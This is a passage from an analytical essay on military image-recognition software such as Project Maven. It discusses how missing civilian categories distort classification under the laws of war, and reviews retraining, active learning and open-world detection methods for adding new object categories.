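A closed-set classifier has no such default. Suppose a classifier that labels people as either "soldier" or "civilian" gives a farmer logits of 1.2 for "soldier" and 1.0 for "civilian". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the software labels the farmer a soldier. A person who thought there was a 45% chance that the farmer was a civilian would be in doubt.

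Removing the civilian category from a classifier hides uncertainty about whether a person is a civilian or a soldier. If the remaining categories are soldier, tank and truck, a farmer might get a probability of 0.99 for "soldier" because he looks nothing like a tank or a truck, even though the image contains no more evidence that he is a soldier. A higher confidence threshold would catch the mistake when the civilian category is present, but not when it has been removed.

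No threshold can reproduce the legal rule exactly. The protocol doesn't define how much doubt triggers the rule, and states disagree. When it ratified the protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the rule for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. The assessment can also use information that a classifier never receives, such as reports from people nearby.

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. In earlier versions of its *Law of War Manual*, the US Defense Department denied that customary law included a presumption of civilian status. The department revised the manual in July 2023 to instruct decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

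This wording makes it important for commanders to know what a label means, because a box marked "soldier" is part of the information available to them. A commander who doesn't know that the software has no other label for a person may treat "soldier" as evidence that the person is not a civilian. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the Barisha review focused on whether troops had acted reasonably on what they knew and did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants. A review of that kind could excuse an error caused by a poor label set without identifying that cause.

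Rejection could bring software closer to the legal rule, but only if users interpret its output correctly. Under the presumption, an unknown person or vehicle is protected until other evidence shows that it is a military objective. The same applies to people and objects that the software has not drawn a box around. An analyst might instead read "unknown" as "a target we have not identified yet".

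### Adding civilian and protected categories

An obvious remedy is to train the software to recognise civilians and protected objects. In the 2022 CNA report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski proposed related uses of AI, including warning when civilians appear near a target and recognising protective symbols such as the red cross.

Results from object recognition give some support to adding civilian categories. A category for ground graders improved Pritt's excavator detector, and categories for ambulances, buses and tractors could similarly reduce the number of civilian vehicles that a detector labels as trucks or tanks. MilCivVeh has a category for civilian cars, which shows that such additions are practical.

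The main objection is that civilian status is not a visual property. Under the law, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. The table gives examples.

| Person or object | What its protection depends on | What one image might show |
|---|---|---|
| Marked ambulance | Its medical use | A vehicle with an emblem, if the emblem is visible |
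| School | Whether armed forces are using it | A building, perhaps with a playground |
| Farm worker with a long tool | Whether the person is taking part in the fighting | A person holding a long, thin object |
| Soldier who surrenders | The surrender | A soldier, perhaps with raised hands |
| Labourers in a van | What they are doing | A van |

A category for marked ambulances can work because the emblem exists to make them recognisable, though a thermal camera may not show it. Children are another promising category, since their size and proportions are sometimes visible even when their clothing is not. A general "civilian" category is much harder to justify. Its training images would have to show people whose status someone had established, and the network might learn only that civilians wear bright clothes or walk in markets. It could then classify a farmer in dark work clothes as a soldier.

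Civilian categories are safer when used to warn against an attack than when used to permit one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that civilians are present at a site, and the software detects them 60% of the time when they are there. If it finds none, there is still about a 9% chance that civilians are present, even if the software never raises a false alarm. A detection could stop a strike, but commanders who take the absence of a warning as proof that the site is clear could become less careful than they were without the category.

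The warnings would also have to work for people of all backgrounds. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines systems whose performance varies with people's social characteristics. For example, a detector whose training images of civilians came mostly from one region might miss people elsewhere who dress differently.

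The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would limit the use of autonomous weapons instead of relying on better recognition. In 2021 it recommended that states prohibit those that target people and restrict the rest, for example by allowing their use only against objects that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present. These limits would avoid the hardest judgements about people, although a weapon allowed to attack tanks could still mistake a harvester for one. They would not have applied at Barisha, where a commander ordered the attack.

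Developers could combine specific civilian categories with a default that leaves military status as "not established" until someone supplies evidence for it. The software could then report "person" or "vehicle" and add a warning for recognisable protected objects. At Barisha, this would have avoided turning a correct detection of the van into a claim about the people inside, although it would not have told the troops who they were.

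### Would Maven have prevented the Kabul strike?

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The target was a white car driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation. US forces had followed it for about eight hours and believed it contained explosives. The military later admitted that the strike was a mistake.

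Kraus reports that Maven played no part in the strike, and that a member of the Maven team later argued on LinkedIn that the ten people would have lived if the project had not been delayed in putting AI on drone video. The team member blamed Google's resistance to the project.

Software could have helped with one of the errors. The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that a child was visible, though easy to miss, in video of the site two minutes before the launch. A detector that marked every person might have drawn attention to the child in time, much as Maven found the person hiding in bushes. Someone would still have had to be watching for the warning and ready to call off the strike.

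A detector would have helped less with the original mistake, which was that the military took containers of water loaded into the car for containers of explosives. An object detector could have correctly labelled the car, the people and perhaps the containers, and an activity recogniser could have reported that people were loading a vehicle. All of these labels would have been as consistent with explosives as with water. Knowing whom Ahmadi worked for and why he was carrying water would have helped more, but the images did not show this.

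The claim about Google is also doubtful. Kraus notes that Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google's departure may have contributed to the delay, but the military did not immediately lose the software.

Kraus thinks AI could plausibly save lives by spotting civilians whom people miss, but that its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because faster targeting can lead to more strikes. If better detection reduced civilian deaths per strike by a third while the number of strikes doubled, total civilian deaths would still rise by a third.

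## Adding categories after deployment

Adding "harvester" to the label set of a detector with a fixed list takes several steps. Someone or something first has to notice harvesters in the video. Staff then gather examples, agree on a name and what it covers, and label the images. Developers retrain the model, test it and send the update to its users. With an open-vocabulary detector, an operator can skip most of these steps by typing the name.

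### Updates in a day

Project Maven built a short version of this cycle in its first year. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described it at a conference in May 2018, according to C4ISRNet. An analyst who saw the software mistake a palm tree for a person could press a button marked "train AI". The software then saved the frames before and after the mistake and sent them to the labelling team, which relabelled them. The developer retrained the model, and the new version went back to the field, all in about a day or less.

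Accounts of the early pace of updates differ slightly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018) reports about six updates in five days in Africa, while Government Executive reports six in about eight days in the Middle East. Both average about one update a day.

Floyd's example involved correcting an existing category, "person", so nobody had to agree on a new name or search older images for examples. Adding a category would therefore take a day at best.

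The US Navy has reported a similar gain with underwater drones. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an exercise in autumn 2023 cut the time for updating the drones' recognition models from six months to a few days. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports that in 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract for software intended to let its underwater minesweepers learn about previously unseen mines in days instead of months.

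Once labelled images are ready, retraining seems to take days at most. The longest delays probably come before that, in noticing an unknown object and finding examples of it, or after retraining, in testing.

### Shared footage and old labels

Ukraine has made examples easier to find by sharing its battlefield data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure platform where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. Another platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds the 5 million annotated frames mentioned earlier, from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. According to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access under an agreement signed on 24 August 2026. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million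 frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can train models there, but the data cannot leave the platform.

A developer who wants a harvester category might find hundreds of harvesters in such an archive. That could be enough, since Pritt's excavator detector improved with only 83 examples of ground graders. But if the existing labels cover only military objects, every unlabelled harvester in the archive counts as background during training. People would have to label those harvesters or leave out the frames that contain them. At five seconds a frame, checking 5 million frames would take one person about 6,900 hours, so developers would want software to pick out the frames likely to contain harvesters first.

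Labelling also requires people with the right skills. Floyd said that some of Maven's best labellers were staff waiting for orders or security clearances. They could label a harvester, but identifying an unfamiliar rocket launcher takes an expert. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that skilled analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Maven, have had to adapt to labelling data for AI, which differs from the agency's usual cataloguing.

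### Choosing which images to label

Active learning reduces the work by having software choose the images whose labels would help a model most. A common rule is to pick the images with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

U = −Σ p_k log p_k

For a clear image of a tank, class probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 give an entropy of about 0.3. For an image of a harvester, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an entropy of about 1.1, so the software sends the harvester image to a labeller first. The labeller's time is wasted if the list has no category for harvesters.

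Open-set active learning is meant to avoid this waste. Lyu and Beksi (2026) use two networks in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*. The first calculates an energy score for each unlabelled image and drops those with high energy, which probably show unknown objects. It learns partly from the 5% of unlabelled images with the highest energy, treating them as unknowns. The second network ranks the remaining images by U + 0.1E, where E is its own energy score, and sends the top ones to people to label.

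In one test, only two of ten categories were on the list, so about 1,200 of every 1,500 randomly chosen images would have been useless. Choosing images by entropy alone could do worse than choosing at random, because it favoured unknown objects. The two-network method produced more accurate classifiers than six alternatives on three collections of small photographs.

The method improves recognition of listed categories, so it discards the images that could lead to a new one. A team looking for new categories could use the same energy score to send the highest-energy images to an analyst, while low-energy images still go to labellers. Lyu and Beksi did not test this use of the score.

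### The first open-world detector

In open-world detection, a model finds unknown objects and learns their categories later. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) defined the task and proposed ORE, a method that builds on Faster R-CNN.

During training, ORE takes the candidate boxes that score highest for containing an object but overlap no labelled one, and labels them "unknown" automatically. It also keeps a prototype p_i, an average list of features, for each category and for "unknown". For an object with features f, the penalty for each prototype is

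ℓ(f, p_i) = D(f, p_i) if the object belongs to category i, and max(0, Δ − D(f, p_i)) otherwise

Here D is a distance and Δ is the minimum separation the developers want. If Δ is 10, a tank whose features lie 3 from the truck prototype adds a penalty of 7, and one whose features lie 12 away adds nothing. Training therefore moves each category's features toward their own prototype and away from the other prototypes.

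In use, ORE calculates the energy of each detection and compares it with two curves, one fitted to known objects and one to unknown objects. Fitting the second curve requires some images with labelled unknowns. A person then looks through the objects marked "unknown", chooses the categories worth adding and supplies labelled examples. The detector trains on these examples, then on a small stored set with at least 50 examples of every category, old and new.

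### Catastrophic forgetting

The stored examples are meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old categories when it trains on new ones. Joseph and colleagues trained an ordinary Faster R-CNN on 20 everyday categories, then on 20 others. Its average precision on the first 20 fell from 56.2 to 4.1. Further training on stored examples raised that figure to 51.1, while precision on the new categories fell from 25.7 to 23.8. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off as common in this kind of training.

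Part of the loss occurs because training changes weights that the old categories depend on. Missing labels add to the loss because if images collected for harvesters also show tanks that nobody labelled, the detector learns to treat tanks as background. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) addresses this by using the old model to label old categories in the new images, although this can copy the old model's mistakes.

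A detector retains old categories much better if the developer stores a few examples of each. In ORE's tests, storing 10 examples per category raised average precision on the old categories from 8.7 to 46.8. Precision was 52.4 with 50 examples and 53.2 with 400. Retaining old categories is harder for a developer who cannot keep old images. This could be the case for a British company that trains on Ukrainian data, unless it also makes its updates inside the platform. *EW-DETR* (2026) is designed to work without stored examples. It scored 75.7 on a measure of how well a detector retains old categories, compared with 0.6 for PROB, an earlier open-world method.

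A military developer might add only one category at a time. Joseph and colleagues tested this by adding televisions to 19 other categories. A standard detector trained on the 19 had an average precision of 70.9 on them, and ORE scored 69.4 on them after televisions were added. Some individual categories changed more. Precision on aeroplanes fell from 77.8 to 67.3, while precision on horses rose from 80.9 to 85.9. ORE trains differently from the standard detector, so adding televisions may not have caused all of these changes. Still, a user who relies on one category needs the result for that category as well as the average.

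### Newer open-world detectors

ORE found few unknown objects, and later methods have improved on this considerably. Majee, Gangrade and Iyer (2025), in *Looking Beyond the Known*, changed how a detector picks its training examples of unknowns. Their method, CROWD, starts with about 500 candidate boxes per image and removes those that match a labelled object or are unlikely to contain anything. It sets aside up to 30% of the rest as background, choosing boxes that look least like the labelled objects. It then picks ten boxes that differ from both the labelled objects and the background, using the measure

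H(A | B) = f(A ∪ B) − f(B)

Here f measures how much varied material a set of boxes contains, so H measures how much the boxes in A add to those in B. A second box around the same harvester adds little to the first. Finally, CROWD trains the detector to keep each listed category compact and separate from these ten.

The table compares CROWD with ORE and OrthogonalDet, the 2024 detector that CROWD builds on. Each stage of the test adds 20 everyday categories. The last two columns give average precision on the same categories before and after an addition.

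| Method | Unknown recall with 20, 40 and 60 listed categories | First 20 categories | First 40 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9%, 2.9%, 3.9% | 56.0, then 52.7 | 39.4, then 38.2 |
| OrthogonalDet | 24.6%, 26.3%, 29.1% | 61.3, then 55.5 | 47.0, then 46.7 |
| CROWD | 57.9%, 53.6%, 69.6% | 61.7, then 56.7 | 47.8, then 48.0 |

Each method lost between three and six points after the first addition and almost nothing after the second. Forgetting therefore looks manageable, at least on average, when developers can store old examples.

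CROWD's high recall calls for more caution. With 20 listed categories, CROWD found more than twice as many unknown objects as OrthogonalDet but made only 8% fewer open-set errors (3,823 versus 4,148). Unknown recall is also unaffected by "unknown" boxes that contain nothing of interest, which an analyst would still have to look at. Majee and colleagues acknowledge that CROWD still selects some spurious examples for training.

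Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, followed 15,704 unknown objects through a detector that had learned 20 categories to find the stage at which each was lost. About a third had no well-placed candidate box. Another 61% had a well-placed box marked "unknown", but the software kept only the 100 top-ranked boxes per image and ranked background boxes above these. Adding a small network that predicts how well each box fits an object raised unknown recall from 0.5% to 43.5%. NEST had the highest recall in its published comparison, but that comparison omits CROWD, whose reported figures on the same benchmark are higher.

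NEST also assigns unknown objects to broad groups, such as "vehicle" or "furniture". With 60 listed categories, it found and correctly grouped 26.7% of all unknown objects. An analyst could use these groups to review unknown vehicles before unknown furniture.

Results on aerial images are similar. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, used a collection with 20 categories, including ships, vehicles and dams. A detector trained on 16 of them found and marked 52.9% of objects from the other four. After it learned those four, its average precision on the original 16 fell from 71.3 to 68.6. In a test that began with four categories and added 16, average precision on the original four fell further, from 79.5 to 70.8. The collection puts all vehicles in one category, so these results don't show what happens when a developer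 adds one type of military vehicle to a list of others.

### Testing the new version

An update can change the results for any category, so testers need to check the whole label set and test unknown objects again. When Joseph and colleagues stored 100 examples per category instead of 50, precision on the old categories stayed at about 52, but open-set errors rose from 7,772 to 11,065. A test that used only listed objects would have missed this increase. Developers also need to recalculate any rejection threshold, because the set of known objects has changed.

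The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires further testing after changes to a system, including checks that new software has not degraded critical safety features. It covers changes in general rather than label sets in particular. Maven passes detections to people and is not itself a weapon, so the directive may not apply to it.

NGA has a separate process for models that analyse images. It launched an accreditation pilot in 2024 (Defense One, 2024) and later accredited two models, one from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process for validating companies' models. It is unclear whether a model would have to repeat this process when a category is added. If so, validation would cause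 most of the delay for any object that people had already noticed and photographed. Even if retraining took only a day, users would not receive the model for another three months.

### Objects that never enter the cycle

If nobody notices an object, the delay in adding a category for it has no upper limit. Maven's button worked because an analyst could see a wrong box around a palm tree. If a harvester has no box, nothing prompts the analyst to report it. Open-world detectors have the same problem, because they can send a person only the objects they have boxed.

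Detectors draw boxes around unknown objects more often when those objects resemble their known categories, which can skew which categories developers add. A tank detector might gain categories for excavators and harvesters but not for mortars and handcarts. Retraining could worsen this skew if the new images also contain unlabelled mortars.

Lowering the confidence threshold would reveal some objects that a higher threshold hides. Floyd described a slider that let one user see only detections with at least 80% confidence and another see everything above 20%. Floyd also said the software had already picked up things that people had missed. A lower threshold cannot reveal an object that has no candidate box.

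People could also check random frames, whether or not the detector found anything in them. If an unlisted object appears in a share p of frames, the chance of finding it at least once in n independent frames is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an object appears in one frame out of 10,000, a person would have to check about 30,000 frames to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take 42 hours at five seconds per frame. The frames would have to come from different times and places, because neighbouring frames of a video show nearly the same scene. The person would also need to mark anything unfamiliar, not just objects that resemble targets. Reports from troops or captured equipment could start the process of adding a category sooner, since they do not depend on the detector.
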